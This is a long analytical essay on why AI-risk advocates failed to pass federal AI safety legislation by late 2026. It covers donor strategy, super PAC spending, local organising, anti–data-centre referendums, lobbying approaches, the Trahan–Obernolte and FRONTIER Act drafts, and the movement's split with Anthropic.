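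Leicht thought this would make the field depend too heavily on one political strategy. The best-funded groups had allied with unions and child-safety campaigners to defend state laws, and donors who favoured a different approach had almost nobody to fund. When Representatives Trahan and Obernolte proposed federal safety rules in exchange for overriding some state laws, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked their draft but admitted it would probably have failed anyway. He feared that other politicians would now avoid proposing any compromise on AI safety.

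The second part of the argument is that a small, recognisable cluster of safety groups is an easy target for opponents, who can often cancel out its spending with much less of their own. Each network also wants to prove that it can win elections, so when one supports a candidate, the other has a reason to attack that candidate. The race then becomes a fight about AI money. Leicht reported that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI at all, and that some early donors regretted having paid for the fight.

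He proposed many separate organisations with different politics, including some that would disagree with one another in public. Donors should say early what they want to support, and established foundations should help new groups hire senior operatives before the money arrives. Donors would have to give up some control, because experienced operatives will not take tactical orders from them.

Supporters of concentration respond with a serious argument that a single large network can find the decisive vote or district and spend enough to affect it, while a dozen small ones may cancel each other out. They also argue that no Democrat can build a majority for AI regulation over the opposition of labour and child-safety groups, so a donor who dislikes allying with those groups might as well fund malaria nets instead. Operatives also defended the spending on Bores, saying that without it Leading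 the Future would have gained a reputation for ending political careers, as the crypto industry's super PAC had.

Leicht replied that extra money soon makes little difference in such fights. It is most useful for finding a message that makes politicians care about AI safety. After that, advocates have to win elections, and even $19 million was not enough to win one primary.

The order of events in 2025 fits poorly with his account of counter-spending. Leading the Future started months before Public First and chose Bores as its top target in November 2025, after he had got a safety law through the legislature. In this case, much of the safety money was a response to the industry's spending. Bores's first big donations may have made him a more tempting target, but Leading the Future would probably have targeted him anyway.

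But donors underestimated the opposition. In October 2025 Neyman reduced his estimate of a donation's value by only about 10% to allow for the attacks it might provoke. He assumed that the industry's super PAC would spend about $2 million if Bores's fundraising drew it into the race, but it spent more than $8 million. If other donors made the same mistake, they greatly overestimated what their money could achieve once the other side responded.

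### What changed when the money came

The funding of 2026 provides a test of the simplest version of the explanation, that advocates failed because they lacked money. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, and super PACs favoring stricter AI rules reported more spending than those favoring lighter ones. If lack of money was the cause, several of the failures should have disappeared.

| Problem blamed on money | What happened by December 2026 |
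|---|---|
| The industry can outspend advocates in elections | Reversed, but Bores lost and most other close results followed the national swing |
| Lobbying groups cannot afford experienced staff | Solved for Public First Action |
| One donor can cripple a group by leaving | Unsolved, since Public First Action relies heavily on Anthropic |
| Republican work lacks funding | Reduced, but four of the five Republicans Public First supported in the races that were not safe lost |
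| Congress passes no law on catastrophic AI risk | Unchanged |

A lack of money alone is therefore a weak explanation. Advocates also got California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act through the state legislatures in 2025, before the large sums arrived. But one election cycle is a short time in which to judge the effect of money on Congress, where a bill can take years and new groups need time to earn trust. Money given in 2026 could still help pass a law in 2027.

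The evidence better supports the claim that the money came from too few people and reached too few groups. The Center for AI Policy said it needed at least $900,000 to restart, about 2% of Anthropic's gift to Public First Action. The field as a whole could have afforded that, whether or not the center deserved it. The new funding also replaced dependence on Good Ventures with dependence on a company that has a commercial interest in AI laws. If Anthropic loses interest after going public, or decides that the campaign hurts its business, Public First Action will have a larger payroll to meet than Bankman-Fried's groups did when they faced the same problem in 2022.

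## The explanation from weak local roots

Public First Action could afford advertisements in any congressional district, but it had few supporters living in most of them. American politicians answer to people who vote, volunteer and organise locally. Effective altruists and AI-risk advocates are few, often move for study or work, and cluster in a handful of cities. The advertisements they buy elsewhere reach voters but don't create a local group that will last until the next election.

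The movement is too small to be a voting bloc. If all 2,078 people who answered the 2024 survey of effective altruists had lived in Carrick Flynn's district and voted for him, he would still have lost by nearly 11,000 votes. The survey missed many members, though, and even a small group can matter in a primary. But its members have to know their neighbours well enough to persuade them, and people who moved to the area for a job two years ago usually don't.

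EA's aims make this harder. Many of the people it tries to help live abroad or have not been born, so they cannot vote in a candidate's district. After the Oregon primary, a forum user asked whether a politician from the movement would put these people ahead of constituents who needed health insurance, and whether opponents could always make that accusation.

### The Oregon campaign seen from the district

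The fullest local account of Flynn's campaign came from the chair of a Democratic group that had sponsored a forum in which he took part. The chair, who also helped run the county party's campaign committee, wrote on the EA Forum that Flynn "remained an enigma to the voters", even though an hour of television often carried three advertisements about him. Flynn's website credited him with directing a billion dollars to health programmes, and people asked the chair what he had actually done and with whom. Flynn promised to defend women's reproductive rights without explaining how. His childhood hardship impressed fewer people than his supporters expected, because so many Oregonians had recently suffered in natural disasters.

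Andrea Salinas, by contrast, was in her third term in the state legislature and had a record on health care, the environment and gun safety. Her father was an immigrant who became a citizen by serving two tours in Vietnam.

Other evidence strongly supports the claim that Flynn had little local backing. The chair found fewer than ten contributions to him from Oregonians outside his family, and more than 750 to Salinas. Protos found that he had raised $20,200 in the state, which is consistent with the chair's count because it equals about seven gifts at the legal limit. His voting record also made him look detached from Oregon. Another forum user was surprised that Nicholas Kristof, a journalist who had written sympathetically about EA and had tried to run for governor of Oregon, did not publicly support him. The same user suspected that sending volunteers from elsewhere to knock on doors had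 been a mistake, but nobody measured how voters reacted to them.

It is harder to establish whether Flynn's unclear biography lost him many votes. It would explain why his support stopped growing once voters knew his name. A reader who had grown up in the district agreed with the chair, but added that because Flynn had not defined himself, voters defined him by the cryptocurrency money. The chair was not neutral, and later asked forum members to donate to Salinas because Flynn's supporters had made her primary so expensive. One reader answered that blaming a defeated rival's donors was a bad way to build a coalition.

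Klee, a business owner sympathetic to EA, drew a different lesson in an essay after the primary. He cited Dominic Cummings, who ran the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union and believed that campaigns can take advantage of waves of public opinion but cannot create them. On this view, Flynn should have campaigned on subjects that Democratic voters already cared about and worked quietly on pandemics once elected. That might have improved his advertisements, but it would not have given him a record or local allies, and the press was already reporting why his donors wanted him in Congress. Klee also wrote mistakenly that Salinas had never run for election, an error typical of people who don't know the district.

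The chair thought the roughly 450 contributions from outside Oregon would have done more for pandemic preparedness if the donors had used the money to approach Salinas. The chair had lobbied mostly at state level and found that time spent with committee chairs achieved the most, especially for someone whose information those chairs trusted.

The 2026 races support the argument only loosely. Scott Wiener won in the city he had long represented, but Alex Bores lost to another Manhattan assemblyman, who had the local party's support, and building that support takes longer than establishing residency.

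### Hobbyists, federations and professional groups

In *Politics Is for Power* (2020), the political scientist Eitan Hersh distinguishes organising from what he calls political hobbyism, following politics for interest or entertainment. In his 2018 survey, a third of Americans said they spent at least two hours a day on politics. Four out of five of them spent none of that time on real political work, and instead watched the news, listened to podcasts and argued online.

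Hersh contrasts them with people such as Naakh Vysoky, an elderly immigrant from Ukraine who organised his neighbours in a Boston housing complex. The neighbours voted so reliably that prominent politicians sought his help. Hersh chose these cases because they succeeded, so they show how organising can produce power but not how often it does.

Effective altruists are not typical political hobbyists, since many avoided following politics at all. But Flynn's supporters were as distant from local organisations as hobbyists are. Most of them helped from other states, by donating and writing to one another, whereas the organisers Hersh describes get their influence from people who see them every week.

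For *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the Harvard political scientist and sociologist Theda Skocpol and her team looked for every voluntary association in American history, apart from churches and parties, that had ever enrolled at least 1% of the country's men or women. They found 58. Most were federations with local chapters, state bodies and a national office, much like American government. Ordinary members paid dues, ran meetings and elected delegates, so the national leaders had people to call on in almost every district.

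One of her main examples is the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans to attend college. The American Legion, a veterans' federation, drafted a generous version, and its thousands of local posts pressed Congress to pass it. The heads of some leading universities had wanted a much narrower program.

From the 1960s these federations shrank while a new type of organisation multiplied. A standard directory listed about 6,000 national associations in 1959 and about 23,000 in 1990. Many of the new groups had professional staff in Washington or New York and raised money from foundations or through mailing lists. Some had no members, and the others often asked their members only for money. Skocpol later applied the same analysis to the climate bill that failed in 2010.

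Most AI-risk groups in Washington closely fit her description of the newer type. The Center for AI Policy had lobbyists, a model bill and a few large donors, but no local members who could have paid its bills or complained to Congress when it closed. But her evidence does not show that such groups must fail. Professional environmental and consumer groups helped win major federal laws in the 1970s, though they had few of the chapters that the old federations had.

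### The campaign against data centres

In 2026 a different group turned worry about AI into votes. On 7 April, Port Washington, a Wisconsin city with a large data centre project, voted by about two to one to restrict future ones. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, called it the first vote of its kind. In June, residents of Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* (Fox Business).

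Then, on 3 November, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists what the other 40 votes did:

| Result | Contests |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned large data centres, or nearly all of them | 12 |
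| Paused development for six months | 3 |
| Added zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused rezoning, land or terms that developers needed | 6 |
| Gave non-binding advice against data centres | 9 |

These places were atypical. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so many of the votes took place where opponents were already organised (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Twenty-one of the 41 were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Still, the opposition extends well beyond these towns. In an election-day poll, about three-quarters of voters opposed building data centres in their communities (Mansoor, 2026, *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*).

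Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, was the main organiser in Ohio. It backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). An affiliate of Leading the Future had spent heavily in the state. Elsewhere, opposition to data centres drew on groups that had existed for years. Mahoney traces much of it to Black-led environmental groups in Memphis that fought pollution from an xAI facility. In northern Florida, an organiser for Black Voters Matter found that people raised utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Climate activists joined as their national agenda stalled (Yoder 2026, *Climate activists take on a new foe*). At a rally in Orangeburg, New York, photographed for Fortune (2026), residents stood with the environmental group Food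 & Water Watch and a local chapter of Indivisible, a progressive network.

Local opponents of data centers asked for something a town could grant. They wanted to keep out buildings that used scarce water, raised electricity bills, made noise and employed few people. A Virginia conservationist quoted in OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) said local governments were "really the only ones who can turn down a data center project". Truthout's *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers, Calls Grow* reports that secrecy made opponents angrier, because officials had often signed agreements not to disclose a project's power use or subsidies.

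AI-risk groups seem to have had very little to do with this. None of them appears among the organisers that Ruddock and Mahoney describe, and none of the measures required safety tests or limited what an AI model could do. Individual advocates may have helped in their own towns. The closest connection was advertising by Chris Larsen's super PAC, which used complaints about data centres to support Bores.

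Local strength has limits too. Conserve Ohio also wanted to amend the state constitution to ban large data centres, but it failed to collect the 413,000 valid signatures it needed for the 2026 ballot, according to The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026). It now hopes for a vote in 2027. Kasler explained in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) that November's record turnout has made the next attempt harder, because Ohio sets the signature requirement as a share of the votes cast in the last election for governor.

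### Whether the energy carries over to catastrophic risk

Polls disagree about how much AI mattered to voters, probably because they asked different questions. In the exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Many people can call an issue important when asked about it, even if very few put it first. Buchanan's respondents still placed AI companies among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

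The wider anger gives AI-risk advocates some grounds for hope. At a *Newsweek* webinar reported by Mills, the Democratic communications adviser Andrew Mamo said voters were less angry about any one use of AI than about feeling that the world was slipping out of their control. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) worried that concentrating on the buildings would distract people from the power of the companies that own them. But they also suggested that, for some people, opposing a data centre may feel like the only tangible way to register their concerns about AI, including existential risk. If they are right, some of these people might join a campaign for safety laws if somebody local asked them.

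Such a campaign would need to ask for something different, however. A town that bans data centres gets what it wanted even if the developer trains the same model in the next county, while a law requiring safety audits would not lower a family's electricity bill. In an EA Forum discussion, *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, one user dismissed the idea of slowing AI through local opposition as "rather silly", because AI companies could pay more for land. That underestimates outright bans, which a higher offer cannot overcome, but scattered local bans still leave companies with plenty of other places to build.

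A state or national moratorium would have more effect on AI development. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) reports that by April 2026, legislators in at least twelve states had proposed one, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a federal version. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. The next governors of Maine and Georgia have both called for a pause. Even some populists who want to restrain the industry think AI regulation should not be tied to the fight over data centres, according to an earlier edition of Gage's guide.

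Jeff Hauser, who runs the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, thinks AI-risk advocates should be less particular about their allies' methods. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026), he argued that people who truly fear extinction should make sacrifices they would normally refuse, as Russia did when it burned its own crops to starve Napoleon's army. By that reasoning, they could support a moratorium even if they thought it crude. But a shared interest in slowing construction would not make the other supporters care about catastrophe, and so far there is little evidence that they do.

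### Lobbies without a mass membership

Many effective lobbies have no mass following. Trade associations win tax breaks and exemptions that most voters have never heard of, and California and New York passed their AI safety laws without a mass movement demanding them. If a few informed people can persuade a committee chair, recruiting thousands of volunteers may be a waste of effort.

Some causes probably don't need a mass movement, but many small lobbies do have local roots. Car dealers are a tiny share of the population, yet almost every congressional district has some, and they employ people, sponsor local teams and know their representative. In 2010 they persuaded Congress to exempt most of them from the new federal consumer finance agency, over President Obama's objections. AI-risk advocates have neither the numbers of the old federations nor the car dealers' local presence. The state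 laws they backed suggest that they can succeed without either when a capable legislator takes up the bill. But they relied on child-safety groups and others that already had a constituency to fight the 2025 moratorium.

AI-risk groups have begun to recruit a local base of their own. PauseAI US had more than 15 local groups in 2025. Even if each were in a different congressional district, they would be present in fewer than 4% of the 435 districts. The Center for AI Policy kept a volunteer network after laying off most of its staff. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence attracted more than 100,000 signatures, but signing online does not put people in contact with their neighbours or their representative.

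Advocates have also approached organisations that already have members. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These allies have far more members, spread across many more places, but those members joined for other reasons.

In November 2026 Vael Gates, who had founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, helped compile a list of such groups. Most of them wrote their own entries, and nobody independently checked the claims, so the list is a poor guide to how many active volunteers they have. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argued that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of AI safety relative to its urgency and potential. Gates also thought there was probably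 little time left to slow AI, and wanted new money within weeks. But as Gates acknowledged, grassroots work takes time. Even with the money, a new chapter may need years to earn the kind of trust that Salinas had in Oregon.

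## The explanation from strategy: quiet persuasion, unclear demands and disputed alliances

AI-risk groups also came late to grassroots work because, for years, most of them preferred to seek influence through experts, staffers and private meetings. Some critics within the movement think that choice hurt the groups more than any shortage of operatives or donors. Others blame them for never settling on what to ask of Congress, or for picking the wrong allies.

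### The case for working quietly

The best argument for the inside strategy is that organisers can still go public if a quiet campaign fails, but they cannot make AI safety obscure again if a public campaign turns it into a partisan cause. A contested AI law needs votes from both parties. Legislators can bargain and change their minds on a technical subject that few voters follow. Once the subject is well known, each party's voters and donors expect the party to take a side, and a member who compromises risks a primary challenge.

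Advocates also feared speeding up the race to build advanced AI. Persuading a government that AI could overpower humanity also means telling it that AI could overpower its rivals. In his 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, Albert Einstein warned of a German atomic bomb and helped start the American programme that built the bomb. Similarly, Transformer pointed out that the literature on AI doom helped inspire Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

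A third worry was that campaigning would drive away experts. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo described two possible futures for the field, and admitted to exaggerating both. It could become the community that knew most about the newest models and so attract the best young researchers. Or it could resemble the environmental movement, reaching more people but appealing less to those who understand the technology.

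Avoiding publicity made most sense while AI companies were also fairly quiet. By 2024 IBM, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were lobbying against strict rules, and in 2025 Leading the Future set out to defeat candidates. From then on, advocates who avoided publicity left the industry to explain AI to voters.

### Telling legislators about extinction

Gabriel Alfour designed the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policy groups act as if legislators knew the case and needed persuading, and so worry about looking respectable and about the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme. He thinks most legislators have never heard about the danger. ControlAI gets attention from the public with advertisements and from politicians with cold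 emails, then tells both plainly that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to a blunt message. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. That is good evidence that lawmakers won't turn an advocate away for being blunt. It is weaker evidence that bluntness helps pass laws, because politicians risk little by signing a statement, ordinary British MPs have little control over legislation, and lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more receptive than those who don't.

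Jason Green-Lowe had a different experience in Congress, where staffers met the idea of a ban with blank stares. That could be because he was mostly speaking to aides, whose job is to judge what could pass, or because AI was less capable at the time.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, makes a similar complaint. CeSIA is a French think tank that briefs policymakers, an interest the essay discloses. The essay ranks policymakers from level 0, those who know that serious people are worried, to level 3, champions who push for safety even when it hurts their own interests. It counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three champions. It also gives a doubling time of 5.5 months for the larger group, which can't be right for the whole period, because growing from a handful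 in early 2023 to 40 by 2026 means doubling about once a year.

The author blames self-censorship for part of the problem. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for international limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared officials would stop reading if the text named a danger those officials doubted, so the final version named no specific risk. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. The author also found that of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover".

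Alfour and the essay disagree about how much one conversation achieves. The essay cites an experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay argues from this that one half-hour meeting with a busy chief of staff does almost nothing, and that legislators need to hear the same message repeatedly from different people. This may be compatible with ControlAI's results, because hearing an argument once could be enough to get a signature, while getting a politician to spend months on a bill takes much longer.

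Both critics still recommend private meetings with policymakers, but they object to hiding the reason for the meeting. An advocate could follow their advice without holding rallies, so the fear of polarisation is a weaker objection to their approach than to a mass movement.

The essay answers that fear by arguing that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed. This goes too far, because advocates still had bipartisan support to lose. Illinois passed its safety bill almost unanimously in 2026, and the main federal safety bill has three sponsors from each party.

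Events may have mattered more than either strategy. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a sharp change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock works at LawAI, the think tank that analysed the 2025 moratorium. Representative Lori Trahan said the announcement had persuaded her to support a federal bill. But she and her co-author could draft one quickly partly because they could draw on years of earlier drafting work, and they copied some of the bill's language almost word for word from California's SB 53.

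### Four competing demands

A legislator who is worried about AI still needs something to vote for. Advocates have offered at least four answers.

| Demand | What the law would do | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Forbid the release of an advanced model without government approval | Can stop a dangerous model in time | Needs expert regulators, and may protect big companies from small ones |
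| Transparency | Make companies publish safety plans and report incidents | Cheap, and informs officials | A company can comply while doing little |
| Liability | Let victims sue the developer | Rewards caution without a new regulator | No company could pay for the worst disasters |
| A halt | Ban development beyond some level of capability | Addresses the danger directly | Needs a workable definition, and other countries to do the same |

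A single law could combine several of these, as SB 1047 did. The disagreement is mostly about whether a modest law leads to a stronger one or takes its place. Supporters of transparency expect disclosures to reveal problems that justify stricter rules. Sceptics can point to xAI, the company of Elon Musk, who often warns about superintelligence. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones framework", and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

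How much people demand also depends on how great they think the risk is. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tentatively estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies continue much as they are, each with perhaps ten people trying to implement safety measures, and about 7% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he has since lowered his estimate of how much the agreement and slowdown would help. Someone who believes numbers anything like these will want more than incident reports, while someone who puts the risk at 1% may consider a halt absurd.

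Even the word "pause" covers several different demands. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the "tools" to slow down, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet*. Protesters have asked chief executives to promise to stop if everyone else does, but Transformer doubted that such a hedged demand could rally many people. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligence.

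Leicht concluded that the movement has "no stable ask", and found the same confusion among its donors. Some want companies to keep their best models inside the lab, while others think that only gradual public release can make AI safe. Some want the government to take over the companies. These disagreements probably make lobbying harder, because an undecided member of Congress can treat them as a reason to wait. The industry has made a simpler request, for a light national standard that overrides state laws.

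Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September 2026 legislators had no consensus and President Trump still opposed regulation, so it would be wrong to blame Congress's inaction mainly on the advocates' unclear demands. One reader of Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* doubted that a movement facing so much uncertainty could have a single plan, or should want one. But the advocates won in California and New York, where sponsors settled on transparency and dropped most of their other demands.

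At the federal level, advocates found it easier to agree on what to block. As a result, many of them opposed a 2026 bill that contained much of what they had asked for.

### What the Trahan–Obernolte draft offered

On 4 June 2026 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft proposed a trade in which Congress would create federal safety rules, and for three years states could not regulate the development of AI models. The safety half, as set out in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), had four main parts:

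- Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes, and report incidents to federal and state regulators. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the plans.
- Each large developer would have to hire independent auditors, who would judge whether its precautions were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors.
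- The same center could receive $100 million a year, up from $15 million, and could pay technical experts more than the normal government scale.
- State attorneys general could help enforce the rules and see the companies' confidential reports.

Bullock considered this the best federal framework anyone had introduced, and thought the audits would be much better than those in Illinois. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. Under the federal draft, an agency could take away a lax auditor's licence. But the draft did not clearly require a company to do anything after a bad audit, and it protected whistleblowers only if they reported a breach of federal law. An employee who reported a legal but dangerous experiment would have no federal protection.

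The larger dispute was over how many state laws the draft would override. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the three state safety laws into national ones, and named only two others, both Californian, that it would override in whole or part. Bullock expected courts to override more. The draft covered state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI, a phrase that no earlier preemption law had used. In similar cases, judges have looked at what a state law does in practice. The Supreme Court once overturned a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, courts might overturn a child-safety rule for chatbots if companies could obey it only by training their models differently.

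Bullock concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good, mostly because it would block stronger laws that states might pass by 2029. Bullock thought it would be "an excellent first step" if it preempted less state law and gave the federal government stronger powers.

### The campaign against the draft

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) launched a Massachusetts petition against preemption in May and began advertising in Trahan's district on 1 June, three days before she published the draft. MacKenzie wrote in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* that over 4,000 people had signed the petition and more than forty civil society groups had sent Trahan a letter. ARI's partners included Public Citizen, Encode and local chapters of Indivisible.

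ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued that states had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled, and that the draft turned a floor under state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". He saw no reason to accept the trade, because Congress could pass safety rules without taking anything away from the states. According to Leicht, the safety coalition also believed it could get a better deal by waiting, as long as the public was growing more worried and states kept passing laws.

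The coalition also had to consider its allies. Child-safety groups and unions had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, and most of them would never accept preemption in return for rules about catastrophic risk. If ARI had supported the draft, it might have faced the next preemption fight without them.

Leicht thought both reasons were defensible but that the campaign's drawbacks were too great. The advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. They did not mention the draft's safety rules. Leicht asked what lesson the campaign held for a politician who cared about AI safety but disagreed with unions about jobs or with artists about copyright. Under divided government, a safety law needs support from conservatives and from moderates who like the technology industry, and the coalition's alliances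 make both groups hard to approach.

Bullock opposed the draft as written, but he was also uneasy about groups that rejected it outright. He thought that without a statute, the government would keep handling dangerous models case by case, as it did in June when it forced Anthropic to withdraw one called Fable 5.

The sponsors returned on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill containing the safety rules.

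| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State rules it would block | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a breach of federal law | No way to report a breach of the new rules |

Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of both versions, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed some of the changes but raised serious objections. He objected that state rules would lapse at once, while the new auditing system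 would take years to set up. Companies would also decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweighed the danger, though the government could stop them.

The bill's sponsors offer a small test of Leicht's fear. All six members behind the June draft also introduced the FRONTIER Act, so the campaign did not scare any of them away. But nobody else had joined them by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The advertisements may have kept some members away, but there were plenty of other reasons not to join. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups and unions had also criticised the draft, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

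ARI therefore probably didn't kill a bill that would otherwise have become law, and its decision to wait looks better since November, because Democrats won both chambers and Trahan offered to let states keep stricter laws. The drawback of waiting is that no federal law yet requires anyone to audit an AI company. ARI had the stronger case on the preemption clause, since even an admirer of the draft's safety rules thought the clause made the whole package harmful. The advertisements are harder to defend, because ARI could have opposed preemption while telling voters and Trahan's colleagues that it wanted the rest of the draft.

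### Whether any AI company is an ally

Advocates are just as divided over Anthropic. Those willing to work with it argue that somebody will build advanced AI, and a cautious company among the leaders can show that safety measures are affordable. Anthropic supported SB 53 when many technology companies opposed such laws, and Public First Action could not operate on its present scale without Anthropic's money.

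Their opponents think the movement has helped create the danger. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field, argues that researchers trying to make AI safe helped the three leading companies "push hard on the path to AGI", meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Safety work became almost impossible to tell apart from work on making models more capable. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* reports that Anthropic removed a core safety commitment in early 2026. This gave the company's critics another argument.

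On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the result as an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the movement that helped create it.

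For lobbyists, being close to Anthropic was already a liability. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses its chief executive of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Any group that takes the company's money has to answer that charge. Publicly breaking with Anthropic makes the charge less believable, and may help with left-wing populists, who, as Leicht noted, want nothing to do with groups tied to AI companies.

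But the statement also accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which is close to what Sacks says. An industry lobbyist fighting a safety bill that Anthropic supports can now quote some of the best-known safety advocates against the company, even if those advocates support the bill.

The statement also does not ask Congress to do anything, and its signatories would struggle to agree on a request. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they include Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos and is a leading voice of the movement to speed up AI, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly available models. Verdon would oppose asking governments to stop the development of superintelligence, as Soares wants.

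The statement came too late to explain any of the advocates' earlier defeats, and Congress has had little time to react to it. The difficulty will come in January, when a new member's office that wants advice on AI safety may hear from both Carson, whose political network Anthropic helped to fund, and the Center for AI Safety, which has just called Anthropic reckless.

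## The explanation from opposition, reputation and institutions

AI-risk advocates might have failed to get a law through Congress even with skilled operatives, steady funding and one clear demand. Most attempts to change federal policy fail. The advocates also faced opposition from some of the world's richest companies, the disgrace of their best-known donor and, from 2025, a hostile White House. If outside forces like these explain most of the advocates' lack of success, the movement's own mistakes made only a small difference.

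### How often lobbying changes policy

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, measured how often lobbying succeeds on ordinary issues as well as famous ones. They sampled lobbying organisations from federal disclosure reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

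| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

AI-risk groups began lobbying Congress in earnest in 2023, so three and a half years without a federal law is an ordinary result. The comparison is rough, though, because many of the 98 issues were small and the researchers counted changes by agencies and presidents as well as new laws. A law regulating a major industry is probably harder to get than the average change in their sample.

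Money predicted the winner poorly. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to campaigns won 47% of the time. Rich groups often had poor allies and rich opponents, which evened out the resources on each side. Large imbalances were rare, but they helped defenders of existing policy, who kept it in six of the seven cases where they had far more resources. Challengers with a similar advantage won some change in only five of twelve cases. A Cato Institute review stressed another of the study's conclusions, that money allows a group to take part even if it doesn't bring victory. The Center for AI Policy could no longer take part once its money ran out.

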